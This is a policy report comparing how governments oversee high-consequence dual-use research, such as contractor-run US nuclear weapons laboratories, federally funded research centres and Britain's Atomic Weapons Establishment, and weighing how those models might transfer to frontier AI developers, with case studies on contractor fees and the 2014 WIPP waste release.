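# Institutional models for governing high-consequence dual-use research, and their transfer to advanced AI

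## What makes research dangerous, and who can be put in charge of it

Dual-use research produces results that can be used for good or for serious harm. Research is high-consequence if misuse, theft or an accident could kill many people or disable vital systems, such as a power grid. Since the 1940s, governments, especially the US government, have kept much of the research that is both dual-use and high-consequence inside unusual institutions: weapons laboratories that the state owns and a university or company runs, research centres that keep a single government sponsor for decades, and private laboratories that need federal permission to hold certain germs. Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, now do research that raises some of the same worries, but they grew up outside these institutions.

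### One discovery, two uses

Export officials call goods "dual use" if they have both civil and military applications. Biologists usually use the term for work that promises a large benefit and carries a large risk, whether or not it has military applications. Grinbaum and Adomaitis (2023), in *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models*, compare the two senses and warn that a loose definition covers far too much. Kitchen knives, for example, are used in at least half of knife crimes, yet nobody holds the manufacturer responsible. One of their criteria is a demonstrable potential for large-scale harm through malice or negligence, which brings "dual use" close in meaning to "high consequence".

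A commonly accepted definition of dual-use research comes from the Fink Report, which the US National Research Council published in 2004. It covers research that could reasonably lead to knowledge, products or technologies that threaten public health, agriculture, the environment or national security. The word "reasonably" leaves a good deal to reviewers' judgement, which they have to exercise before anyone knows how the experiment will turn out.

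Nuclear fission is the standard example of dual-use research. The Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme to build an atomic bomb, also led to nuclear power stations. Reactor designers and bomb designers both need to know how readily a nucleus splits and how many neutrons it releases when it does.

The most debated case in biology is H5N1 bird flu. In 2012 two teams reported that they had altered the virus so that it spread through the air between mammals. To find the genetic signature of a strain that could cause a pandemic, they made a virus that had not existed before. Virologists call this gain-of-function research, which means changing an infectious agent so that it causes worse disease, spreads more easily or infects new hosts, in order to predict how viruses evolve and to design vaccines. In July 2026 the US Government ended federal funding for the kinds it considers dangerous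 (*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, 2026). But the research has real benefits, and the American Society for Microbiology objected that the banned categories were broad enough to impede the response to future outbreaks (CIDRAP, *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*).

In AI, a language model that can find and repair software flaws can also find them for an intruder. Grinbaum and Adomaitis argue that research on powerful generative models should be classed with the H5N1 work. They adapted to language models the seven categories that a US biosecurity advisory board drew up in 2007 to identify worrying experiments. Some of the adaptations are strained. For example, undermining a vaccine becomes outpacing the tools that detect machine-made content, which is a problem of a different order.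 They are more convincing against the objection that germs exist in nature and models do not, since the altered H5N1 did not exist in nature either.

They also raise a harder difference, which is the generality of AI models. A reviewer can read a virologist's proposal and ask what the new virus might do, but nobody can list in advance what people will do with a model that writes code, answers chemistry questions and drafts letters. There may therefore be no single experiment to flag.

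### Accident, theft, and misuse by the people in charge

An accident is harm that nobody intended, for example when a laboratory worker inhales the pathogen she is studying or an air filter fails. The WHO's *Laboratory biosecurity guidance* (2024) uses "biosafety" for the containment practices and equipment that prevent accidents. The counterpart in AI is a system that causes damage its developers did not intend.

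Theft means that someone takes dangerous material or knowledge out of the institution. The thief may be a stranger or an insider with authorised access. In biology, protection against theft is called "biosecurity". Knowledge is harder to guard than material, as Soviet spies showed when they got through the Manhattan Project's security. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works that draw nuclear lessons for AI, reports the philosopher Toby Ord's conclusion from this episode that even with security as tight as that of the wartime bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, the key ideas behind powerful AI would leak and rival teams would stay close behind.

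The remaining danger is that the institution or its sponsor will deliberately misuse the research. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons but kept making them in a secret programme. In 1979, anthrax accidentally escaped from one of the programme's military plants, at Sverdlovsk, and killed at least 66 people. The plant's security did not prevent the misuse, because its guards and secrecy were there to protect the programme.

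Official definitions are poorly suited to the risk that a research sponsor will itself misuse the work. The US Government defines biosecurity as protection against "unauthorized access, possession, loss, theft, misuse, diversion, and intentional release", which mostly suggests an outsider or a disloyal employee. A sponsor has authority over the site and can authorise whatever it likes. A sponsor's purposes are hardest to judge from outside in biodefence research. The WHO acknowledges in *Questions and answers on governing dual-use research* (2026) that its main framework on the subject does not explicitly refer to this field, although it considers the framework's tools "equally applicable" there.

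Measures against one danger can make another worse. Secrecy helps prevent theft, but it keeps out people who might notice a bad design or a bad purpose. Zaidi and Dafoe, whom Hatz cites, argue in their work on the early nuclear years that secrecy can severely damage deliberation inside an organisation.

### The university contract for Los Alamos

The contractor-run laboratory came out of a dispute over who would employ the atomic bomb's designers. In 1942 the experiments for the bomb were spread across universities in the United States. John Manley, the physicist coordinating them, could not discuss secret work by telephone, so he spent his time travelling. *The University of California and the Mobilization of Science for National Defense* (Seidel, 1992) recounts how Manley and J. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the theoretical work at Berkeley, decided that everyone had to be in one place.

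General Leslie Groves, the Army officer who took over the project that September, wanted a military laboratory. Robert Bacher and I. I. Rabi, two of the physicists whom Oppenheimer was trying to recruit, objected. The best people already had war work, and as civilians they could choose their jobs, so Groves compromised. *Groves-Conant Letter to Oppenheimer* (Groves and Conant, 1943), Oppenheimer's letter of appointment, divided the work into two periods. During the experimental period, the laboratory would be "on a strictly civilian basis" under a contract between the War Department and the University of California. Once large-scale and dangerous work began, no earlier than January 1944, commissioned officers would make up the scientific staff. Bacher submitted a resignation that would take effect on the day of the change, but the laboratory stayed civilian.

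The record suggests that the scientists objected to joining the military, although the story is sometimes told as a refusal to become civil servants. Freedom from federal pay and hiring rules was a real advantage of the contract model, but it matters more to the later history than to the 1943 agreement.

The university had little say. By the time it came to negotiate, the site, the equipment and many of the people had been settled, and Seidel calls the contract an afterthought. Robert Underhill negotiated for the university's governing board without being told what the laboratory was for. He heard that it would never have more than 250 people or cost more than $7.5 million a year. Seidel concluded in 1992 that the university had only nominally operated its weapons laboratories, supplying purchasing and personnel services without directing the work in any meaningful way. The fact that an institution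 employs a laboratory's staff is therefore weak evidence that it is in charge of the research.

The university's president intended its involvement to end with the war (Pelfrey, 2018, *History's Coils*), but the arrangement became permanent. According to the Department of Energy (2021), the government kept it because officials wanted to control the production of fissionable material without losing the academic and industrial expertise that had built the bomb.

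### Five arrangements

The institutions that now do this kind of work differ in who owns the site, who employs the staff, who sets the rules and who checks compliance. The fifth arrangement, private ownership, has two rows in the table because a licence changes who sets the rules and who checks compliance.

| Arrangement | Example | Owner of the site | Employer of the staff | Who sets the rules | Who checks |
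|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government-owned, government-run | National Energy Technology Laboratory | Federal government | Federal government, with support contractors | Energy Department | Energy Department |
| Government-owned, contractor-operated (GOCO) | Sandia National Laboratories | Federal government | A Honeywell subsidiary | Energy Department, through the contract | National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the Energy Department |
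| Federally funded research and development center (FFRDC) | Lincoln Laboratory | Federal government | Massachusetts Institute of Technology | Defense Department, under federal rules for FFRDCs | Defense Department |
| University-run | Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory | Federal government, on a university campus | University of California | Energy Department and the university | Energy Department |
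| Private, licensed | Texas Biomedical Research Institute | The institute | The institute | Federal law for listed germs; funders and the institute for other work | Federal inspectors, for listed germs |
| Private, unlicensed | OpenAI | The company and its landlords | The company | Mostly the company | Mostly the company |

The government directly operates only one of the Energy Department's 17 laboratories, the National Energy Technology Laboratory, and contractors run the other 16, according to *Director's Corner*, which Brian Anderson wrote as head of that laboratory. In a government-owned, contractor-operated (GOCO) laboratory, the government sets the mission and the contractor carries it out with its own business methods, as Sandia National Laboratories explains in *Sandia's Government Owned/Contractor Operated heritage*. Sandia adds that contractor staff are largely insulated from political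 pressure and can speak as "honest brokers". This is Sandia's description of itself, and it needs to be checked against what has happened to people who spoke up.

The categories of government-owned, contractor-operated (GOCO) laboratory and federally funded research and development centre (FFRDC) overlap. The first is defined by who owns the site and employs the staff, and the second by a relationship with a sponsoring agency. The Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* (2021) treats FFRDCs as a special type of GOCO, and the Energy Department's 16 contractor-run laboratories are all FFRDCs. To create one, an agency must show that neither its own staff nor ordinary contractors can meet a long-term need as effectively. The centre then gets access to government and supplier data, some of it sensitive or proprietary, that a normal contractor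 would not see. In return, it must avoid conflicts of interest and may not use that access to compete with private firms for federal research contracts. Twelve agencies sponsored 42 FFRDCs in 2021, and the centres received $15.4 billion in the 2020 financial year, about a tenth of federal research spending.

Berkeley fits three rows because it is government-owned, an FFRDC and university-run. A university-affiliated research center, or UARC, is a clearer example of a university in charge. It sits within a university, must include education in its mission, and has more freedom than an FFRDC to compete for outside contracts. There were 13 in 2021, all with military sponsors. UARCs are also supervised less closely. The Defense Department must approve all of an FFRDC's work before it goes on contract, whereas a UARC answers to its sponsoring service or agency on policy and contracts.

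The government's power over private laboratories depends heavily on the legal basis for oversight. A private institute that wants to hold select agents, the pathogens and toxins on a federal list, must register and admit inspectors. The July 2026 policy on gain-of-function research instead applies through conditions on grants. An institution that takes federal life-science money must check all its work in the field, including privately funded projects, against the government's definitions. An institution that takes none is only "strongly encouraged" to do the same, though not doing so could hurt its chances of getting federal money later. The US Government acknowledges in a footnote that stopping such research everywhere would require further legislation.

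### Where the AI companies fall

As of December 2026, frontier AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google belong in the last row. They are private companies that own their sites and computers or rent them from other companies. They own the results, including the model weights (the file of numbers that makes up a trained model), and sell access to their models.

The risks that AI companies themselves have described make the comparison with weapons laboratories a serious one. Grinbaum and Adomaitis note that OpenAI's published 2023 commitments gave examples of how AI systems can lower the barriers to developing biological, chemical and radiological weapons, and that Anthropic studied that year whether language models could be used to design biological weapons. Models have become much more capable since then.

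Government oversight of dangerous biology does not cover most of this work. Under the July 2026 policy, purely computational research, including designing new biological agents on a computer, is not prohibited unless it involves a foreign country, institution or person on a list of concern. Nextgov, in *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026), contrasted this with the administration's warning a year earlier that AI could "create new pathways for malicious actors to synthesize harmful pathogens". For now, the White House science office will convene a group to monitor the field.

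In each of the other rows, the government has something it can withhold: the site, the contract, the sponsorship, the grant or the licence. To an AI company, it is mainly one customer among many. The government is also in a weaker bargaining position than in 1943, when Groves had the money, the land and the uranium and needed scientists. AI companies already employ the scientists and hold the machines and the finished models, so a government that wanted a Los Alamos for AI would have to buy them out, compel them or offer them something they lack.

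The critics whom Hatz reviews also note that a nuclear weapon is one narrow kind of device, while AI is a general-purpose technology with uses across the economy. AI is digital and hard to detect, it develops quickly and unpredictably, and experts disagree about how dangerous it is. Hatz still sees value in the comparison, because learning which difference would make a nuclear arrangement fail for AI is itself a lesson. Theft is one example. A stocktake can reveal that plutonium is missing, but not that someone has copied model weights, because the original stays where it was.

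## Government-owned laboratories run by contractors

Most of the people who make American nuclear weapons work for contractors. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) is the part of the Energy Department that oversees the weapons laboratories and plants. In the 2022 financial year it had about 1,800 staff, while its contractors employed about 59,000 people at its eight sites, according to *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2025), an audit for Congress by the Government Accountability Office (GAO). The contractors work under management and operating contracts, which are long-term agreements for an outside organisation to run a government-owned site.

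### How the contract works

Congress funds the weapons programmes each year, and a contractor's workload can rise or fall with the budget. Programme offices at NNSA headquarters then assign the work. They help to develop the requirements and set the standards, and they coordinate the sites, because modernising a weapon generally involves all eight. Before each year begins, NNSA also writes down what it expects of each contractor and how it will judge the results.

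The contractor hires and manages the staff, runs the buildings, buys what the site needs and places subcontracts. Much of this has little to do with research. GAO found that support work, such as maintaining the grounds and providing security, generally made up 25 to 50 per cent of contractors' costs in 2015.

A management and operating contractor draws money directly from a federal account, whereas an ordinary supplier sends an invoice and waits for approval. Officials are supposed to review the contractor's spending once a year to check that it was allowable. All of NNSA's contracts reimburse costs and add a fee, which is either fixed or depends partly on the agency's yearly grade of the contractor. This leaves the government with most of the financial risk. A fixed price would make the contractor absorb any overrun, but it requires a clear specification, which nobody can write for research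 whose outcome is unknown.

A federal field office at each site oversees safety, security and the contract day to day. Its contracting officer must consent to certain subcontracts before the contractor can award them. NNSA also approves the contractor's annual pay rises and the cost of staff benefits.

The contracts generally run for five years, with options that can extend them to ten. When the agency chooses a new operator, the site, the equipment and nearly all the staff below the top managers stay. Western Electric originally owned the company that ran Sandia, Lockheed Martin owned it from 1993, and a Honeywell subsidiary took over in 2017. Los Alamos has had three operators since 2006, counting the University of California, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Master Government List of Federally Funded R&D Centers* (2026). Keeping the staff preserves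 both their unwritten knowledge and their habits, so a new operator may change less than the announcement suggests.

The government can dismiss a laboratory's operator because it owns everything the operator would leave behind. It does not have this leverage over a frontier AI developer.

### Who pays for an accident

A serious nuclear accident could bankrupt almost any operator, so the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires the Energy Department to indemnify its contractors. If a nuclear incident harms the public, the government pays the claims against the contractor and its suppliers, up to a ceiling. Congress set that ceiling at $10 billion in 2005, and it rises with inflation. The indemnity applies even if the contractor was grossly negligent.

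Few companies or universities would take the work without the indemnity, but it also gives an operator less to lose from carelessness. In 1988 Congress tried to restore some of the incentive to be careful by letting the department fine contractors that break nuclear safety rules. It exempted several non-profit operators at first. Since 2005 a non-profit's fines in a year cannot exceed its fee, which is small compared with the damage a plutonium release could do.

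Price-Anderson covers only nuclear incidents, so the operator of a government AI laboratory would have no automatic protection if a model caused damage outside the site. The operator could ask for an indemnity under a 1958 law that lets some agencies cover unusually hazardous defence work, or Congress could pass a new law.

### The rules for federally funded centres

NNSA's three weapons laboratories are also federally funded research and development centres (FFRDCs), so they are also subject to *Part 35* (2026) of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the US government's purchasing code. Before creating a centre, an agency must make sure that neither the government nor existing contractors can meet the need as effectively. It must also define the centre's mission clearly enough to separate its work from everyone else's, and have enough expertise of its own to judge that work objectively. The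 head of the agency must approve the centre's creation.

In return for its special access to data, staff and facilities, the centre must disclose its affairs fully to its sponsor and avoid conflicts of interest. The ban on competing with private firms has exceptions. A centre may bid for a contract to run an FFRDC, and it may work for other agencies if the private sector cannot do the job. The ban also need not extend to the parent company. Running Sandia does not stop the rest of Honeywell from bidding for federal work. An AI company that ran a centre could presumably keep selling models to the government, which would make the conflict-of-interest rule very important.

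An agreement with a sponsor lasts at most five years and can be renewed for up to five years at a time. Before each renewal, the sponsor must review whether it still needs the centre and whether another source could do the work. The review also covers the centre's efficiency, objectivity and cost control. A centre can pass many such reviews. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, for example, has operated under the same contract since 1964, according to the Congressional Research Service. *FAR Overhaul*, a shorter and renumbered version of the rules, keeps these requirements. The Department of Defense's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 35* has required the department's contracting officers to use this version since February 2026.

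The requirement for an expert sponsor is probably the hardest to meet. According to the Congressional Research Service, a 2022 GAO audit found that the Defense Department office that sets policy for the department's centres did not have yearly access to information on how well they were performing. A sponsor of AI research would be at a greater disadvantage, because AI companies employ so many of the people who could judge the work.

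The United States had 41 of these centres in February 2026. They spent $31.8 billion on research and development in the 2025 financial year, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *R&D Spending at Federally Funded R&D Centers Holds Steady in FY 2025*. The Energy Department supplied $18.2 billion and the Defense Department $7.1 billion. Sandia, at $4.7 billion, and Los Alamos, at $4.1 billion, were the largest spenders. After inflation, total spending fell about 2 per cent from the year before. Total spending in the same survey was $23.5 billion for 2020, and part of the rise since then comes from a change in how Idaho National Laboratory classifies its work.

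Congress has been wary of letting the model spread. Every year since 1993, it has barred the Defense Department from using appropriated funds to establish new centres. It also caps the staff time the department can buy from existing ones.

### When should a government contract out?

Oliver Hart, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny gave the standard economic answer in *The Proper Scope of Government* (1997). They start from the premise that a contract cannot specify everything a government cares about. For example, a prison contract can fix the number of beds and meals but cannot fully describe how guards should behave in a fight.

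In their model, a manager can put effort *e* into cutting costs and effort *i* into improving quality. Cutting costs saves *c(e)* but does damage *b(e)* to quality, and improvements are worth *β(i)*. Both kinds of effort have diminishing returns. Society does best if the manager keeps cutting costs until one more unit of effort saves one unit net of the damage, or *c′(e) − b′(e) = 1*. A private owner keeps the whole saving and does not bear the damage, so he continues until *c′(e) = 1*, which is too far. To be paid for an improvement, he has to renegotiate with the government, and he gets half its value. He therefore stops improving quality at *β′(i) = 2*, short of the best level for society, *β′(i) = 1*.

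A government employee needs approval for either kind of change and receives even less of the gain, so he tries less hard at both and does too little. An owner cuts costs too much, so the case for keeping a service inside government is strongest if cost-cutting would do serious damage that a contract cannot prevent.

The contractors that run weapons laboratories differ from the private owner in the model, even though the laboratories seem to provide that kind of service. They do not own the site, and because the government reimburses their costs, they do not keep any savings. Skimping on safety training would save the government's money rather than the contractor's, but the contractor also has little reason to control costs at all. The theory therefore suggests that waste is a bigger danger at these laboratories than corner-cutting, unless the fee rewards savings, which would restore the incentive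 to cut corners.

AI companies are more like the private owner, since they keep whatever they save. Safety testing takes time and money, and an outsider would struggle to specify in a contract how much testing is enough. Customers and concern for reputation may encourage more testing, but customers cannot easily see what a company left untested.

### Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment

Contractors ran Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment (AWE) for 28 years before the country ended the arrangement. AWE designs, makes and maintains Britain's nuclear warheads at Aldermaston and Burghfield, in Berkshire. The Ministry of Defence brought in a contractor, Hunting-BRAE, in 1993. In 1999 it awarded a 25-year contract to AWE Management Ltd, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Atomic Weapons Establishment (AWE) Written Ministerial Statement* (2020). By 2020 Lockheed Martin held 51 per cent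 of that company, and Jacobs and Serco held 24.5 per cent each. The ministry owned the sites, and AWE Management's subsidiary, AWE plc, employed the staff.

The most troubled project was MENSA, a building at Burghfield where workers were to assemble and take apart warheads. The National Audit Office's *Managing infrastructure projects on nuclear-regulated sites* (2020) reported that its forecast cost had risen from £734 million in 2011 to £1,806 million and that it was running 6.3 years late. The ministry paid for the increases. In 2014, 91 per cent of AWE's contracts with its own suppliers reimbursed the suppliers' costs, so AWE passed their overruns on to the taxpayer.

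Until 2016, if work slipped into the following year, the contract counted the unspent money as a saving and gave AWE a share of it. The ministry caused some of the delays itself because it needed to reduce its spending in the current year, and it kept paying AWE's management fees while the work was late. Together these arrangements contributed to a £97 million increase in cost. The late building is close to what Hart, Shleifer and Vishny would predict when an operator is rewarded for spending less.

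The rest of the overrun is harder to blame on contractor operation. Costs also rose on two projects that the National Audit Office examined at nuclear sites owned by the contractors, by 116 per cent for BAE Systems' submarine facilities at Barrow and by 45 per cent for Rolls-Royce's reactor-core facilities in Derby. On all three projects, the ministry had allowed building to start before the requirements or the designs were ready. The auditors traced 48 per cent of the combined £1.35 billion increase to these early starts. AWE's projects were approved in 2011, but ministry officials did not see that progress was poor until late 2013 and did not grasp the scale of the problem until 2015.

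The ministry accepted much of the criticism. It told a UK parliamentary committee that poor contracting had made it hard to give contractors incentives to improve, and it called its past arrangements for nuclear work "fragmented and balkanised".

The ministry had already tried to repair the AWE contract. In 2016 the two sides agreed to settle the scope, schedule and cost of work every one to three years, which improved oversight, but a review the next year found the new terms poorly suited to a long construction project. In November 2020 the ministry announced that it would take over AWE plc. It said the change would simplify the relationship, make management more agile and make it easier to invest in staff and buildings, and it thanked the contractor and blamed nobody. In *No Go for GOCO*, a commentary for the defence think tank RUSI, Tom Plant and Matthew Harries read the decision as the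 government's conclusion that the contractor model was not working.

Plant and Harries doubted that state ownership would be enough. The ministry had lost so much nuclear expertise that it relied on staff loaned from AWE. A customer that depends on its supplier for expertise cannot easily judge that supplier's work, whether the supplier is state-owned or private. They did expect AWE to become more open, because it would come under the Freedom of Information Act, which had not applied to it under private ownership.

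The transfer took place on 1 July 2021. The Ministry of Defence's *AWE plc transferred to the MOD* gave the aim as better management of the warhead programme and value for money. The private shareholders have gone, but AWE plc still employs the workforce, holds the nuclear site licences and operates the sites under a contract with the ministry, as the Office for Nuclear Regulation describes. UKGI, the body that manages state shareholdings, now shares the shareholder's role with the ministry and helped to recruit a new board, according to its *Atomic Weapons Establishment*.

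The state also took on the company's obligations. In July 2022 the ministry guaranteed AWE's pension scheme, according to UK Parliament's *Atomic Weapons Establishment Pension Scheme* (2022). Record-keeping has remained poor. The ministry's 2024–25 accounts valued AWE's unfinished building projects at £6.13 billion, including £1.5 billion for old projects whose value had not changed for several years. The ministry could not produce evidence for the £1.5 billion, and the auditor qualified his opinion on the accounts, according to the National Audit Office's *Spending watchdog issues qualified opinions on Ministry of Defence accounts*.

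The government has now committed £15 billion to the warhead programme during the current Parliament, according to Defence Industry Europe's *Britain commits £15 billion to sovereign nuclear warhead programme* (2026). AWE plans a ten-year rebuilding project at Aldermaston, where more than half of the 1,200 buildings date from before 1960. *Plans for 10-year nuclear weapons factory rebuild* (Hinman, 2026) reported that AWE expected to apply for outline planning permission this winter. The rebuild will be a better test of state operation than anything since 2021, because MENSA's design and most of its cost were settled under the old contract.

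A second British case gives firmer evidence on cost. The Nuclear Decommissioning Authority, which cleans up old civil nuclear sites, used to contract out their management and now runs them as subsidiaries. The National Audit Office's *Decommissioning Sellafield* (2024) puts the saving at £170 million a year. It also records delays of up to 13 years in removing waste from four of Sellafield's oldest facilities, so the cheaper arrangement has not kept the work on schedule.

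### Too many rules, or the wrong ones

American laboratories have complained for decades that their agency supervises them too closely, whereas the British ministry supervised its contractor too little. In 2014 a panel created by Congress and led by the former Lockheed Martin chief Norman Augustine and the retired admiral Richard Mies concluded in *A New Foundation for the Nuclear Enterprise* that creating NNSA had failed to fix the management of the weapons complex. The panel said that federal officials were checking individual transactions when they should have been holding the laboratories accountable for results, and that trust between the two sides had broken down.

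The Congressional Research Service traces similar complaints about the Energy Department's laboratories as a whole. In 2013 three think tanks of differing politics, including the conservative Heritage Foundation, objected that a growing chain of officials had to approve decisions that laboratory managers should have made themselves. A national commission on the laboratories argued in 2015 for a return to the original arrangement, in which the government would set the direction and supply the money, and each laboratory would decide how to do the work. In exchange, the laboratory would have to meet a high standard of openness and accountability.

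The rules were a response to failures at the laboratories. In 2004, for example, Los Alamos closed for seven months, at a cost of $370 million, after staff mishandled classified data and a laser partly blinded a student. After an episode like that, adding a check is safer for an official than removing one. The three think tanks wanted the department to punish the laboratory at fault, if necessary by dismissing its contractor, without imposing new rules on the others. This is sensible if the fault is local, but one laboratory's accident sometimes reveals a weakness that the others share.

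Since 2002, well before these complaints, the department has been moving towards contractor assurance systems, in which the contractor monitors its own performance and federal officials study the resulting data. The National Academy of Public Administration urged caution in 2013, because some of the systems were more mature than others and the department needed to verify that they could catch problems early. The approach reduces the number of approvals, but it depends on contractors finding and reporting their own faults.

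NNSA tried again in 2022. An internal team made 18 recommendations, which the agency turned into 15 reforms covering contracts, recruitment and programme management. GAO found that NNSA considered 11 of them implemented by early 2025. But most of the plans for the six reforms GAO examined closely lacked proper goals or ways of gathering evidence, so the agency could not tell whether those reforms had solved the original problems. By September 2024 NNSA had disbanded the reform teams' reporting structure. Its guidance still required federal review or approval for more than 30 kinds of personnel decision.

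Despite these checks, the government still lacks a clear view of total costs. A second GAO audit titled *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2025) reported that the agency and Congress had difficulty working out what whole programmes cost because each contractor tracks its spending differently. NNSA can review a laboratory's pay rises in detail and still struggle to compare the cost of the same kind of work at two sites. Congress had told NNSA to introduce common financial reporting, as far as practicable, by December 2020, but 17 of GAO's recommendations on the subject were still open in July 2025. The complaint about micromanagement is therefore only partly answered, and requiring fewer approvals would not resolve the auditors' concerns.

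## Paying, grading and replacing the contractor

The government reimburses a weapons contractor's costs, so the contractor's profit can come only from its fee. NNSA sets most of that fee through a yearly grade. It can also extend a good contractor's contract or look for another contractor.

### One year at Los Alamos

The company Triad National Security has run Los Alamos since 2018. NNSA's *FY 2025 Performance Evaluation and Measurement Plan* (2024) set the terms for grading it in the financial year that began in October 2024. The plan had six goals, each with a share of the award fee, including 35 per cent for nuclear weapons work and 10 per cent for science. Each goal had a list of objectives, most of them broad. A few "key outcomes" were specific enough to check, such as running the plutonium building around the clock four days a week.

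During the year, NNSA collects evidence from inspections, audits and the contractor's own monitoring, and gives the contractor feedback twice. After the year ends, the contractor hands in a self-assessment and may ask to meet the official who decides the fee. That official's decision is final, and the dollar amounts in the plan are only guidelines.

The grading scale is severe on paper. A contractor rated "Excellent" on a goal earns 91 to 100 per cent of the money attached to it, one rated "Very Good" earns 76 to 90 per cent, and one rated "Good" earns 51 to 75 per cent. A contractor that meets its overall requirements but has slightly more problems than successes is rated "Satisfactory" and earns at most half. One rated "Unsatisfactory" earns nothing.

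NNSA published the grades in December in its *Triad National Security, LLC Performance Evaluation Report* (2025). The last column of the table shows each goal's money multiplied by its percentage.

| Goal | Available | Grade | Share earned | Earned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | $9.96 million | Very Good | 90% | $8.96 million |
| Global nuclear security | $2.85 million | Excellent | 93% | $2.65 million |
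| Science and technology | $2.85 million | Excellent | 98% | $2.79 million |
| Running the site, including safety and security | $4.27 million | Very Good | 85% | $3.63 million |
| Construction and infrastructure | $4.27 million | Good | 75% | $3.20 million |
| Leadership | $4.27 million | Excellent | 93% | $3.97 million |
| Total | $28.46 million | Very Good | 89% | $25.20 million |

These sums are small for a laboratory of this size. The award fee was about 0.6 per cent of the $4.1 billion that Los Alamos spent on research and development that year, and the $3.3 million that Triad failed to earn was less than 0.1 per cent.

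The fee is larger at Y-12, the uranium plant in Tennessee. Its contractor, Consolidated Nuclear Security, managed spending of $2.67 billion a year, according to NNSA's *Consolidated Nuclear Security, LLC Performance Evaluation Report* (2025). The company earned about $70 million for running the plant, which is 92 per cent of the $76.5 million award fee available and 2.6 per cent of the spending. It earned another $20 million for managing construction of a new uranium building.

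Several NNSA contracts have also let a contractor earn extra years through good performance, but lately the agency has used extensions less selectively. According to GAO, a team reviewing contract terms said NNSA would extend nearly all its existing contracts to the longest term their options allow. The new contract for Pantex, the Texas plant that assembles warheads, runs for five years and has three possible five-year extensions instead of the usual one-year options. Longer terms mean the agency holds fewer competitions, but they also give it fewer occasions to threaten a contractor with one.

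### Why a bigger bonus can make a site less safe

Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom set out the basic difficulty with bonuses in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), using the case of an employee with two tasks, one easy to measure and one hard. At a weapons laboratory, output such as milestones met or plutonium cores delivered is easy to measure, while care over safety is hard to measure because nothing happens when it succeeds.

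In the simplest version of the model, pay is

*w = F + bq*

where *F* is a fixed sum, *q* is measured output and *b* is the reward for each unit of it. Measured output depends on the effort *x* that a manager puts into production, plus luck. Her effort on safety, *s*, is missing from the equation because nobody can measure it well enough to pay for it. If both kinds of effort come out of the same limited supply, raising *b* draws effort away from safety.

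Suppose the manager divides ten units of effort between output (*x*) and safety (*s*), so that *x + s = 10*. Without a bonus, her professional judgement would lead her to split them evenly. Her discomfort at moving away from an even split is *(x − 5)²*, measured in the same units as her pay. A bonus of *b* per unit of output effort earns her *bx*, so she shifts effort towards output until *b = 2(x − 5)*, or *x = 5 + b/2*. With a bonus of 2, she puts six units into output and four into safety. With a bonus of 6, she puts eight into output and two into safety.

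Suppose the laboratory's value to the government is *x* multiplied by *s*, since an unsafe laboratory does not stay open for long. As the bonus rises from 0 to 2 to 6, that value falls from 25 to 24 to 16. Average measured output rises by 60 per cent over the same range, so an official who looked only at output would think the bonus was working.

The best bonus in this example is zero. Holmström and Milgrom showed that a fixed wage can be the right choice even if the employer can measure output perfectly. But the example assumes that the manager's total effort never changes. If a bonus also makes people work harder overall, a small one may be worth paying. Another remedy is to give the two jobs to different people, so that whoever looks after safety has no output bonus.

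NNSA's fee is less crude than the equation, because officials do grade safety. At Los Alamos, however, safety, health, the environment and waste together make up one of seven objectives under the goal for running the site, alongside others such as legal work and information technology. If the seven counted equally, this objective would be worth about $610,000, against nearly $10 million for weapons work. This figure somewhat understates safety's weight, because NNSA treats safety as part of every goal and can also limit a contractor's ratings, though only after a serious event.

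Graders also depend on what the contractor tells them. In 2025, NNSA complained that Triad had been late in telling NNSA's local officials about drone incursions, an impaired security officer and details of unplanned environmental releases. NNSA made this complaint under the leadership goal, for which Triad earned 93 per cent.

### The drum that burst

The hardest test of the fee came from a waste drum at the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant (WIPP), a repository under the New Mexico desert where the Energy Department buries waste contaminated with plutonium and similar elements. On 14 February 2014, an underground incident there released plutonium and americium into the environment, according to the department's *Operating Experience Summary* (2015). The source was a 55-gallon drum that Los Alamos had packed. The release contaminated 21 people with low levels of radioactivity, according to Nuclear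 Watch New Mexico's *DOE releases Investigation of Incident at WIPP by Technical Assessment Team*.

Investigators traced the release to a heat-producing reaction between organic material and nitrate salts, according to the Health Physics Society's *DOE Report on February 2014 WIPP Accident* (2015). The organic material was a wheat-based cat litter that workers had used instead of a clay-based one to soak up liquid in the waste. The nitrates supplied oxygen, and the wheat served as fuel. The investigators concluded that the release was preventable and found shortcomings in both contractor and federal processes, according to World Nuclear News' *Procedural errors led to WIPP release, say investigators* (2015).

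The accident closed WIPP, and it did not resume burying waste until January 2017. In its 2014 recovery plan, the Energy Department estimated that reopening would cost about $242 million, not including a permanent new ventilation system.

At the time, a consortium called Los Alamos National Security ran the laboratory. It earned $51.9 million in the 2013 financial year, including 82 per cent of the performance-based fee, according to POGO's *Watchdogs Urge Energy Department to Slash Award Fee for Contractor* (2014). POGO, a campaign group that investigates government waste, questioned that award with good reason. The laboratory had paused work at several nuclear facilities that year, and some were still not back to normal operation when the drum burst.

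The grades for the accident year closely resemble what Holmström and Milgrom's model would predict. In its *Los Alamos National Security, LLC Fiscal Year 2014 Performance Evaluation Report* (2014), NNSA counted 127 completed weapons milestones, a success rate of 100 per cent, and graded the weapons work "Very Good". It graded operations "Unsatisfactory", chiefly because of the waste. Officials could count milestones all year, but they learned of the mistake in the drums too late.

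This does not prove that managers neglected waste to earn their fee. The failures in federal supervision would have mattered under any payment system, and NNSA itself earns no fee.

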